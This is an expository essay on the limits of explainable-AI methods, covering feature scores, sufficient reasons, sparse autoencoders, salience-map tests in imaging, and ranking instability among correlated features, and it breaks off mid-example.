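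For such decisions, Rudin offers an alternative model with three if-then rules that use only age and the number of past crimes. It predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of 130-item forms will contain at least one error. Unlike separate feature scores, a short list of rules also shows how features combine. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed policy, under which anyone who wants to use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives would first have to prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

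The case is strongest for tables of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, Rudin found that the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Images are harder, because a rule about individual pixels would mean little to a reader. Rudin thinks developers can make image networks more readable in some ways without losing accuracy, but this is a weaker claim than saying that three rules could replace the network.

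Finding the best simple model can also be difficult. Vidal and Ferry (2026) explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* that many such problems are NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. But software for one common class of these problems is now 1,000 to 1,000,000 times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware, and a recent algorithm can choose among 100,000 features for a linear model.

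Correlated features remain a problem even in a model that anyone can read. Equally accurate rule lists, like equally accurate neural networks, can use different features, so reading a rule list explains its decisions but doesn't establish which feature matters in the world.

### Reasons with a logical guarantee

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, prefer explanations that come with a proof. A sufficient reason is a set of features X whose values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other features take:

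for every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

Here v is the case to be explained. Removing any member of the set must also break the guarantee. Marques-Silva and Huang call a feature irrelevant to a decision if it belongs to no sufficient reason.

The main example for this view is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which behaves like an alarm that sounds if the power is on and exactly one of three sensors is triggered. When the power is on and no sensor is triggered, the alarm is silent. The three untriggered sensors guarantee silence with or without power, so they form the only sufficient reason and the power is irrelevant. Yet the power gets the largest Shapley value, 0.172, compared with −0.120 for each sensor.

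To see how common such conflicts are, they examined all 65,534 functions of four yes-or-no features that don't always give the same answer:

| Conflict | Functions with at least one such case | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a score other than zero | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
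| An irrelevant feature has the largest score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The alarm example doesn't quite establish Marques-Silva and Huang's conclusion that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations. The positive score correctly reflects that the alarm is more likely than average to sound when the power is on. It is misleading only if someone reads it as a reason for the silence. The counts also give every possible function equal weight, and most of these functions are probably very different from a trained classifier.

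Five features allow about 4.3 billion functions, and *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that such exhaustive search doesn't scale beyond a few features. Finding sufficient reasons is also hard for large models, and Vidal and Ferry still list scale as an important challenge for such exact methods.

When features depend on each other, some combinations of their values may be impossible, such as a 35-year-old in the "older" life stage. The guarantee has to hold for every combination, including these, so a reason may include features that are needed only to rule out cases that never occur.

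### Actual causes

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) addresses this by adding a causal model of the features. It uses a definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, under which a set of features is an actual cause of a decision if changing their values would change the decision and no smaller part of the set would be enough. The other features respond according to the causal model, except that the definition allows some of them to be held at their actual values.

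In one loan example, a network gives an applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.50 or above as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. High expenses are an actual cause of the decision, because without them the risk falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also an actual cause, but only if unsecured exposure is held fixed. Otherwise, the causal model changes that feature too, and the applicant remains high risk. The only sufficient reason for the decision is high expenses and negative cashflow together, which doesn't show that changing either one could be enough.

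The algorithm avoids trying every combination by calculating limits on the network's output for many combinations at once. It discards a group of combinations if none of them can change the decision, and splits any group that is still undecided. In tests on artificial data, it finished every run with up to 28 features within three minutes, but all runs with 34 features timed out.

Strobel and colleagues also explained a network that flags US households on food assistance for a review of their benefits. Treating the features as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were false according to the causal model. This supports accounting for dependence between features, but 23 causes for one decision is still a lot to read.

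The method works only for yes-or-no features and assumes that someone has supplied a correct causal model. The researchers could build one for food assistance from the regulations, but there are no comparable rules for the pixels of a chest X-ray.

### Looking inside the network

Other researchers study a network's internal activity instead of its inputs. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity from a few active components, called latents. Ideally, each latent stands for one concept, such as "cities in the USA". Researchers usually call these concepts features too, although they are patterns inside the network rather than inputs.

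Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an autoencoder with too few latents mixes correlated concepts together. They first tested an autoencoder with a single latent on an artificial network with two concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the latent learned only the first. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the latent mixed in the second at about a quarter of the strength. When the concepts tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second.

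A latent can mix two concepts because training minimises the average squared error. Suppose the first concept occurs alone 30% of the time and together with the second 10% of the time. A latent that represents only the first concept has an average squared error of 0.10. Adding about 0.3 units of the second concept for each unit of the first reduces the error to 0.07, so training favours the mixture.

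Chanin and colleagues then tested autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents on two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. They added 64 latents to each trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had been clean, they should have changed in the directions of the new ones no more than they would by chance. In every autoencoder, they changed more than that, and the effect was much larger in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. In a separate test, a new latent responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

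More latents reduce this mixing but worsen another fault, in which a latent for a general concept fails to respond to some specific examples. The latent for US cities might not respond to New York, because New York has its own latent. Chanin and colleagues partly balanced the two faults with a nested autoencoder and improved several measures of quality, but they don't expect this to remove either fault completely. They suspect that mixing helps explain why autoencoders often do worse than simpler methods at detecting concepts, but they haven't shown this experimentally. The language models they tested were also tiny by current standards.

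### What a score can still do

Defenders of feature scores can reply that both impossibility theorems prove only that failures are possible, not that they are common. For a linear model, all the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues tested correctly predict the effect of changing a feature. A score can also correctly answer a narrower question. In the income example, the score of 0.10 is exactly how far the applicant's output lies above the average under both model A and model B, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict the effect of a raise.

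Rudin likewise concedes that many so-called explanations are useful "summary statistics" of a model's predictions, and objects partly to calling them explanations. Bilodeau and colleagues don't consider the goals of explainable AI impossible either. They want researchers to define the task first, then look for a method that demonstrably works for it.

One such task is deciding what to test. Nobody can try every combination of pixels or words, so a rough list of candidates can save work. When LIME gives the word "Posting" a high score, a developer can delete the word and run the classifier again. If the output changes, the developer has direct evidence of the word's effect that doesn't depend on the score being right.

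A low score is less useful, because the feature may still affect the model's output. An auditor who needs to know whether sex affects a hiring model's output, or whether the scanner's code affects an X-ray network's, has to change that feature and check the output. Bilodeau and colleagues add that users can't tell in advance whether a method will work for their task unless they know a lot about the data and the model. Before relying on scores, a user could at least test the method on similar models whose behaviour is known.

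## Do salience maps show what a network has learned?

Researchers have tested salience maps by planting marks in images, scrambling a network's weights and covering the regions a map highlights. Most maps carry some information about the network. But several popular methods also highlight whatever is bright or sharp-edged, so the highlighting of a region is weak evidence that the network learned to rely on it.

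### The photographer's watermark

In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a network that distinguished photographs of horses from photographs of cars. The maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than in the other, so the network could use it as a shortcut. The case raised hopes that salience maps could expose such faults in general. According to *Feature salience*, medical researchers now use maps to check whether a network responds to the disease or to something incidental.

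The argument combines two observations, that the map highlighted the watermark and that the watermark was associated with the class. It also needs a comparison with a network that ignores the watermark. If the map would highlight the watermark for that network too, the highlight is no evidence of what this network learned.

### Cats, dogs and a logo

Benedict Clark, Marta Oliveira, Rick Wilming and Stefan Haufe made that comparison in *Feature salience*. They prepared three versions of a collection of 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the first, a light, translucent logo appears on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so a network that used only the logo would be right 80% of the time. In the second, the logo appears on half of the dogs and half of the cats. The third has no logos. They trained 25 small networks on each version and tested them on all three. On the scale used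 here, 1 means that a network always ranks a dog above a cat, and 0.5 is the result expected from guessing.

| Logo in the training images | Tested with logo on 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | Tested with logo on 50% of each | Tested with no logo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of dogs, 20% of cats | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 50% of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row learned the shortcut. They do worst when the logo appears on half of each class, because it then makes half the cats look more like dogs to the network. Removing the logo from every image harms the ranking less, because all the images then lack the same clue. The networks in the second row were trained on just as many logos but do equally well with and without them.

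Clark's team then added the logo to every test photograph and made maps with five methods. Three were Integrated Gradients and two versions of LRP: the ε-rule and the αβ-rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. Gradient SHAP averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. Deconvolution, an early method from Zeiler and Fergus, passes a network's activity back to the pixels. The measure was

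relative importance = average |score| of the logo's pixels ÷ average |score| of all pixels

so a value of 2 means that the logo's pixels scored twice the average. Averaged over cats and dogs, the results were:

| Method | Logo was a shortcut in training | Logo was uninformative in training | No logo in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
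| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

In the same photographs without the logo, those pixels scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The logo therefore got high scores whether or not it had been informative, and the highest scores came from networks that had never seen it. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave the logo 1.7. The results were similar when the logo's position varied from image to image.

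Across all the networks, the presence of the logo accounted for between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the logo had been a shortcut or uninformative in training accounted for only 2% to 3%, though this slightly understates the effect of training because half the images had no logo. With the αβ-rule, adding the logo raised relative importance by 1.0 in networks that had learned the shortcut and by 0.7 in networks for which it was uninformative. With Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.7 and 0.6. The maps therefore differed on average, but a developer usually has no second network for comparison.

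### Brightness and edges

Clark's team concludes that the main influence on the scores is visual conspicuity (how strongly something stands out to the eye), which the team calls "salience". Two further experiments support this conclusion.

In the first, they stored the same photographs with the colour scale reversed, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The networks were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε-rule, the logo now lowered the relative importance of its pixels. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for networks that had seen the logo in training. The likely reason is that these methods assign little importance to pixels with values near zero, and reversing the scale gave the light logo low values. Part of the score therefore depends on a convention for storing images. Deconvolution and the αβ-rule still highlighted the logo,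 as the edge detector did, which suggests that they respond more to sharp edges than to brightness.

The second experiment changed whole images. It used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, each described by its hue, lightness and saturation. In one version, Clark's team darkened half the animals and lightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these images scored 0.97 on similar ones but only 0.64 when lightness was no longer related to the class. Dark images were as informative as light ones, so a method that tracked the shortcut should have given lightness a higher score in both kinds of image. Four of the five methods gave it a higher score in light images and a lower one in dark images, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth, deconvolution, gave lightness a slightly higher score in both kinds, and only in networks that had learned the shortcut.

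### How far the logo experiment goes

A salience map can be faithful to the network even when it gives an uninformative feature a high score. The accuracy of the networks trained without the logo fell from 0.90 to 0.87 or 0.85 when it appeared, so the logo affected their outputs. Networks trained with the logo on half of each class may have used it as a suppressor. Clark's team compared the maps with the logo's role in the training data. A direct test of faithfulness would instead compare each map with how much adding the logo changed the network's output.

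Their use of absolute scores also hides a possible difference between the networks. If two of the logo's pixels score 3 and −3, they cancel out, whereas if both score 3, they contribute 6 in total. The average absolute score is 3 in both cases. Signed scores might have distinguished a logo that consistently counts towards "dog" from one that pushes the output in both directions.

All the networks were of one type, with only three rounds of convolution, and the methods ran on their default settings. The defence of default settings is reasonable, because a developer who doesn't know the right answer can't tune a method to find it. A bigger limitation is that the experiment left out occlusion and Grad-CAM, which is the most common method in medical research. It also didn't control how informative the animals were, so the animals' pixels may have scored higher than the logo in some images.

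The experiment casts doubt on whether a highlighted watermark means the network has learned a shortcut, at least for these five methods. A developer who saw the watermark highlighted for a network from the second group might retrain the network to remove a fault it didn't have. The map in the horse case was still useful because it drew attention to something worth checking. Maps can help in this way only when the shortcut is visible. If a network relies on the overall lightness of a photograph, no spot on the map will look suspicious to someone who doesn't already know what to look for.

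### Random weights and planted patches

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed an older set of tests, called "sanity checks", for whether a map depends on training at all. One of them replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the map again. The random network has learned nothing, so if the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the original network learned. According to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), the checks showed that some methods can be insensitive to the network's weights or to the labels of its training images.

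Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tested salience maps that combine a layer's activations without using the gradient of any class score. The maps barely changed when the researchers randomised the final part of the network, so they are unsuitable for explaining why the network chose one class over another.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because a map can change completely and still be wrong about both networks. The maps in the logo experiment depended on training, since networks that had never seen the logo gave it the highest scores, but they still weren't a reliable sign of the shortcut. A partial failure can also be hard to interpret. Even random filters respond to edges, so a faithful map of a random network might still show the outline of a dog.

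Another way to test a map is to add something irrelevant to the images. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) describes a network trained on images with a patch unrelated to the task. The maps still gave the patch nonzero scores, and the paper concludes that maps can be "untruthful".

A patch can be useless to a network and still affect its output, so that conclusion doesn't quite follow. If the patch looks the same in every training image, its effect on the output is constant, and training creates little pressure to remove it. Changing the patch later might then change the output, and the gradient would correctly reflect that. The paper similarly suggests that maps are noisy when a network fails to filter out irrelevant features on the way to its output. It also notes that not all the noise comes from such features.

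### Covering what the map highlights

Deletion tests measure faithfulness more directly. They cover the patches of an image in order of score, highest first, and record the network's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly, giving a small area under the confidence curve. Insertion tests start from an empty image and restore the highest-scoring patches first, so a faithful map should give a large area.

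Deletion tests share a weakness with occlusion. The network's confidence may fall because the covered patches look strange, not because they hid something important. In 2019, Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed removing the highest-scoring pixels from the images and training a new network on what was left, so that the gaps would no longer be unfamiliar. If the new network does much worse, the missing pixels were important. When they ran this test, several methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels.

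But retraining can make a correct score look wrong. In the bank example, suppose the classifier uses only debt, and debt and late payments always go together. If the bank removes debt and retrains, the new classifier can use late payments and do just as well. A high score for debt would then look like a mistake, even though it correctly describes the original classifier. Images are especially prone to this problem because neighbouring pixels are so similar. The test therefore shows whether the data contain a substitute for the removed pixels, not whether the original network used them. The new network can also learn from the shape of the gaps, for example if they follow the outline of a dog.

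Poolpol and colleagues note that filling every gap with the same fixed value can distort such tests, and that later researchers developed more realistic ways to fill the gaps. One of these, ROAD, estimates each missing pixel from its neighbours and doesn't require retraining.

*Feature salience* raises a different objection, that deletion tests reward methods for highlighting suppressors, because removing a suppressor makes predictions worse. This is a good reason not to use the tests to judge how well a method finds shortcuts, but it is not a flaw when testing faithfulness, since the network does use the suppressor.

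### Breast MRI

To see how much the filling matters, Poolpol and colleagues applied deletion and insertion tests to a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They used 1,022 scans, 116 of them for testing, and compared seven kinds of map. They covered patches in black, in white or in the darkest value found in the scan. They also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer leave a patch out of its calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, for three of the seven kinds of map and for patches covered in random order.

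| What replaces the patch | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient Attention Rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Nothing (attention masking) | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

HiResCAM looks no better than chance when tested with black patches, but clearly better than chance with attention masking. The black value lay far outside the range of the real scans, so even randomly placed patches quickly destroyed the network's confidence, and a good map could do little better. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that all the maps were worthless.

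Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines attention weights with gradients, did best with every filling, and the differences between the two were too small to rank them. Poolpol and colleagues say that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the filling, which is true of how the methods compared with chance but not of which two did best.

Much of Grad-CAM's success came from explaining one class at a time. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its result under attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the 0.512 for random order. Raw attention maps aren't tied to any class, so they are at an unfair disadvantage when compared with maps made for one class.

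In an example of a malignant scan, all the methods that explain a single class highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's map was the most diffuse. But Grad-CAM was the most faithful in the insertion test, scoring 0.637 compared with 0.505 for random order. Grad-SAM, another method that combines attention with gradients, also highlighted the lesion but scored only 0.525.

This evidence comes from one network on one task, and the network was right only 57% of the time. Low accuracy doesn't invalidate the test, because a faithful map should describe a poor network as accurately as a good one. But the ranking of the methods might differ for a better network.

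### Why a doctor's outline is a different standard

Many medical studies judge a map by whether it highlights the area that a doctor has outlined. This measures localisation, not faithfulness. Suppose a network detects collapsed lungs from the presence of a drain. If the outline contains only the lung, a faithful map that highlights the drain scores poorly, while one that highlights the lung scores well despite failing to show the shortcut. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues explain that outlines record where the target is, while the evidence a network relies on is internal and may lie elsewhere.

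Some maps can even score well without using any information from the network. If lesions tend to occur in the same part of the image, a map that always highlights that part will often be right. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) cites a finding that a map of typical lesion locations can outscore trained classifiers.

Jaheen's own study examines whether maps locate cancers less well in dense breasts. Dense tissue and many lesions both appear white on a mammogram, so a lesion can be hard to see against the tissue around it. The study used 1,345 mammograms with cancers that radiologists had outlined, and three types of network that distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell within 5 millimetres of the cancer in 58% of mammograms of non-dense breasts but only 44% of those of dense breasts. Jaheen also compared the average score inside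 the lesion with the average score in the rest of the breast:

| Method | Fewer hits per 100 cancers in dense breasts | Lesion-to-background ratio in dense breasts | The same ratio for comparable cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 14.1 | 45% lower | 10% lower |
| Integrated Gradients | 10.4 | 35% lower | 7% higher |
| Occlusion | 12.7 | 59% lower | 32% lower |

The last column adjusts for differences between the two groups, such as lesion size and type. Most of the change comes from lesion type. In dense breasts, 59% of the cancers were calcifications (clusters of tiny calcium specks), compared with 32% in non-dense breasts, and all the methods did worse on calcifications than on solid lumps. After adjustment, only the gap for occlusion was statistically significant, and it came mainly from one of the three networks. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, all three gaps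 were small and none was significant.

However, the adjustment may remove part of density's own effect. If dense tissue hides lumps from radiologists, a larger share of the cancers they find in dense breasts will be calcifications, so density partly causes the difference in lesion type. An analysis that adjusted only for factors that precede density's effects left Grad-CAM's ratio about 30% lower. Patients with dense breasts received worse maps under both analyses.

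Jaheen added three controls to find out whether the images, the networks or the map methods were responsible. The first was a conspicuity map, which marks small spots that stand out from their surroundings and uses no network. Its lesion-to-background ratio was 26% lower in dense breasts, so cancers there are less conspicuous. The unadjusted gaps for all three methods were larger, but after correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's was significantly larger. The second control randomised the networks' weights. This removed the gap for Grad-CAM, and for Integrated Gradients on the one type of network tested, so those gaps depended on something the networks had learned.

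The third control measured how much the networks relied on the cancers. Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the network's output fell, then did the same for areas of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The networks relied less on the lesion in dense breasts, and the difference remained after adjustment, though with more uncertainty. So some of the maps that missed a cancer may have faithfully shown the network's failure to rely on it, even though they would count as errors when compared with the doctor's outline.

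Jaheen also used ROAD to compare the effect of removing the highest-scoring pixels from each image with that of removing the lowest-scoring ones. Removing the highest-scoring pixels had the larger effect in 94% to 99% of the images. This shows that the maps carry information about the networks, but a map can pass this test while missing much of what a network uses. All the images were digitised films from one collection, and none contained a cancer that dense tissue had hidden completely.

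### Networks that read diffraction patterns

In some cases, materials scientists have been able to tell networks apart by their salience maps. In October 2026, Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published a study in *Communications Materials* of two networks that estimated the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy. The networks based their estimates on X-ray diffraction patterns, which record how a crystal scatters X-rays. Both had first been trained on ordinary photographs, and one had also been trained on simulated diffraction patterns. The researchers then trained both on 250 real patterns.

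The two networks were similarly accurate, but Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that attention maps and robustness tests showed they used different evidence. The network with extra training on simulations relied on the Bragg reflections, the part of the pattern that shows the crystal's structure, while the other relied on background texture and pixel noise.

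Visual prominence is a poor explanation for this result, because both networks analysed the same kind of image and one map highlighted the background. The robustness tests are important evidence because they can show that a network's predictions depend on the noise. The news report gives the findings of the maps and the tests together, so it doesn't establish that the maps alone would have been enough.

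A second example comes from a network that identifies which of two nickel compounds produced a diffraction pattern. *LiNiO2/NiO Phase Prediction Using Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that when the network chose the lithium compound, Grad-CAM highlighted one small area with no bright spots, and the highlight followed that area when the researchers shifted the pattern. In another map, the highlighted region closely surrounded a spot without overlapping it. The researchers interpret this as the network avoiding the spots and focusing on seemingly empty regions.

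The highlights clearly do not just mark whatever is bright. But Grad-CAM's maps are coarse, so a highlight beside a spot may still come from the spot. The researchers could test this by running the network with the empty area covered, then with the nearest spot covered.

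## Do correlated features have one correct ranking?

The two networks that estimated crystal phases were about equally accurate but used different evidence. When features are strongly correlated, retraining a model can also change the evidence it uses, so a feature that ranks first in one model may rank second in the next. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking can stay the same across such models while still describing each one and ordering every pair of features. Much of their short proof follows from the definitions, and it does not establish how often rankings reverse or whether a reversal means that a score was wrong.

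### How retraining reverses a ranking

In a standard breast cancer dataset, a perimeter measurement and an area measurement have a correlation of 0.98. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 boosted-tree models on these data, each with a different random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), and ranked the features by the average size of their Shapley values. The order of perimeter and area flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

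Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) explain how this happens in a companion paper, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, so if the first tree splits on perimeter, it uses up part of the information that perimeter and area share. They argue that perimeter then keeps a slight advantage in later trees, and that this advantage builds up. They tested this on groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9. The top feature's share of the group's credit grew as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged the scores of independently trained models with the same total number of trees. A bigger model therefore doesn't solve the problem. One with about 15,000 trees had the least reproducible rankings of all the approaches they tried.

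In a neural network, the random starting weights can play a role similar to that of the first tree. Apicella and colleagues separately varied the starting weights, the order of the training examples and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. On tables of numbers, changing the starting weights generally led to the least overlap between the networks' top features, even when the networks predicted the same class. On images, the three sources of randomness had more similar effects.

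### The theorem and its proof

Let φⱼ(f) be the overall score of feature j in model f. Caraker and colleagues ask for a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful to every model f, which means that it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f).
- It is stable, which means that it stays the same whichever model the training produces.
- It orders every pair of features, without ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, there are two models, f and f′, that rank them in opposite orders:

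φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′)

Researchers call this the Rashomon property, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

If the two features are debt and late payments, a ranking that orders every pair has to put one of them first. If it puts debt first, it also does so for f′, because the ranking is stable. But late payments have the higher score in f′, so the ranking isn't faithful to f′. If it puts late payments first, it isn't faithful to f, where debt has the higher score.

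The result follows almost entirely from the definitions. If two models rank features in opposite orders, a single fixed ranking can't match both. The proof doesn't use correlation, which only makes it more likely that such models exist. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is deliberately simple. They checked it with Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step, but this can't establish that real models satisfy the proof's assumption. The result is separate from Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which limits what a single model's scores can predict.

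The best argument for the assumption relies on symmetry. Suppose that swapping the debt and late-payment columns would leave every statistical relationship in the data unchanged, including those with repayment. If a model gives debt the higher score, swapping its debt and late-payment inputs produces a model that is just as accurate on average but gives late payments the higher score. If the training procedure also treats the two features alike, both rankings are equally likely.

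Real features are rarely this interchangeable. For the ranking of two correlated features to be unstable, they must also be similarly important. In Caraker and colleagues' results on LendingClub data, applicants' age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. Caraker and colleagues state this condition in one part of their paper, but elsewhere they write that no standard training procedure can escape the theorem once features are correlated.

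### Predictions that need further assumptions

The paper also predicts how unevenly boosted trees divide the credit. If the feature that the first tree uses has a correlation of ρ with another feature in its group, then

score of the first feature ÷ score of the other = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

This ratio is about 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and grows without limit as ρ approaches 1. It follows from assuming that a feature's score is proportional to the number of splits that use it, and that in a model with T trees, the first feature gets T/(2 − ρ²) splits and each of the others gets (1 − ρ²)T/(2 − ρ²). Dividing the first number by the second gives 1/(1 − ρ²).

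When Caraker and colleagues counted the splits in trained models, the ratios were far lower at high correlations:

| | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.33 | 1.96 | 5.26 | 10.26 |
| Trees with one split | 1.32 | 1.42 | 1.99 | 2.16 |
| Trees three splits deep | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.30 | 1.32 |
| Trees six splits deep | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.90 | 2.03 |

One reason is that a single yes-or-no split captures only part of the information in a feature, at most 2/π (64%) of the variance if the feature is normally distributed. Caraker and colleagues therefore offer a corrected formula, 1/(1 − αρ²), where α = 0.6 fits the trees with one split. With that value, the formula gives 1.6 instead of 2.8 at ρ = 0.8 and can't exceed 2.5. They describe their formulas as order-of-magnitude predictions, and the theorem doesn't depend on them.

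The paper predicts that other kinds of model will behave differently. For a Lasso, which tends to keep only one of several correlated features, the ratio is infinite. In a random forest, the trees don't depend on each other, so the ratio should approach 1 as the number of trees grows. The paper doesn't test either prediction.

### How often rankings reverse

To measure how common reversals are, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds on each of 77 public datasets. They examined pairs of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below -0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, in at least one such pair, each feature ranked above the other in at least 3 of the 20 models. By this definition, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The rate was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

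The survey shows that many benchmark datasets contain some unstable pairs, but it doesn't show that 68% of published rankings are unreliable. One unstable pair is enough for a dataset to count as unstable, even if both features are near the bottom of the ranking, and large datasets have many more pairs. Caraker and colleagues consider the 68% figure conservative, because 20 models can miss a pair that flips slightly more than 10% of the time. But chance can also inflate the figure. A pair that takes the less common order only 5% of the time has about an 8% chance of doing so in at least 3 of 20 models. A dataset with 20 such pairs would have an almost 80% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs behaved independently.

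Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the breast cancer data, which have 30 features and so 435 pairs. Across 20 networks, 380 pairs (87%) flipped more than 10% of the time, compared with 162 (37%) for the boosted trees. These counts include uncorrelated pairs and some variation from the choice of test cases. When Caraker and colleagues kept the test cases fixed, the count for boosted trees fell from 162 to 102.

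The networks' scores were KernelSHAP estimates, so some flips could have come from sampling error. To check, the researchers explained the same network 20 times with different samples. Only 47 pairs (11%) were unstable, and perimeter and area never changed places. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the networks.

Sampling can matter more when the scores explain a single decision. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* gives an example in which two explanations of the same network's refusal of a loan share none of their top three features. In its experiments, retraining generally caused more disagreement than sampling on smaller datasets and less on larger ones. The breast cancer dataset has only 569 cases, and Caraker and colleagues averaged the scores over many of them, which probably cancelled some of the sampling error. If a ranking reverses, a good first check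 is to explain the same model again and see whether the order changes without retraining.

### Sea temperatures with known answers

Real data don't come with correct scores, so Krell, Mamalakis and colleagues (2025), in *The influence of correlated features on neural network attribution methods in geoscience*, created artificial data for which they knew them. Each input was a map of sea surface temperatures with 460 ocean cells. Every cell had its own randomly generated function Cᵢ, and the outcome was the sum:

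y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₆₀(x₄₆₀)

The correct score of cell i is therefore Cᵢ(xᵢ). The researchers started from the correlations in real sea temperatures and strengthened them in steps, which gave nine levels. At each level they used four training sets, ranging from 1,000 to a million maps, and trained ten networks on each, for a total of 360. The ten networks differed only in their random starting weights.

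Stronger correlation didn't reduce the average match between the networks' scores and the correct ones. With 1,000 training maps, the match improved at first, possibly because the maps became smoother and the task easier. But the spread in match quality widened considerably, with a sharp increase at the sixth level, so some explanations matched the correct scores closely and others poorly. Training on a million maps removed most of this spread. Shapley values and the gradient times the input gave similar results.

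A poor match can mean that the explanation is wrong about the network, or that the network has learned a different function from the one that generated the data. Krell and colleagues think the second was the main cause. When they replaced cells with other values, the agreement between the scores and the change in output did not change much as correlation increased. Networks whose scores agreed with each other also tended to be closer to the correct answer. Disagreement between retrained networks could therefore be a warning sign when nobody knows the correct scores, although networks can also share a mistake.

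Scoring squares of 2 × 2 cells instead of single cells improved the match substantially, which suggests that the networks mostly differed in which of several neighbouring cells they used. It made almost no difference whether the researchers scored each square as a unit or added up the scores of its cells. They take this as further evidence that correlation hadn't distorted the scores, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two calculations give the same result for any network that only adds up separate effects, as the true function does, however correlated the cells are. In an earlier study of FogNet, a network that forecasts coastal fog, Krell and colleagues found that changing how they grouped the features could reverse the conclusions.

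Fluri, in *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, found that the match with the correct scores got considerably worse at higher correlations. That study used very small networks and both positive and negative correlations, whereas Krell and colleagues pushed all the correlations in the positive direction. Either difference might explain why the results conflict. In both studies, the correct scores describe how the data were generated, so an explanation that matches them poorly may still describe the network accurately.

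### Why methods disagree about one network

Rankings can conflict even without retraining or correlation. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, trace much of the disagreement between methods to the baselines they use. One of their examples is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃² + x₄ + noise

where x₁ has an average of 0 and x₂ an average of 2. For a case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, a network that has learned this formula perfectly would get the following scores:

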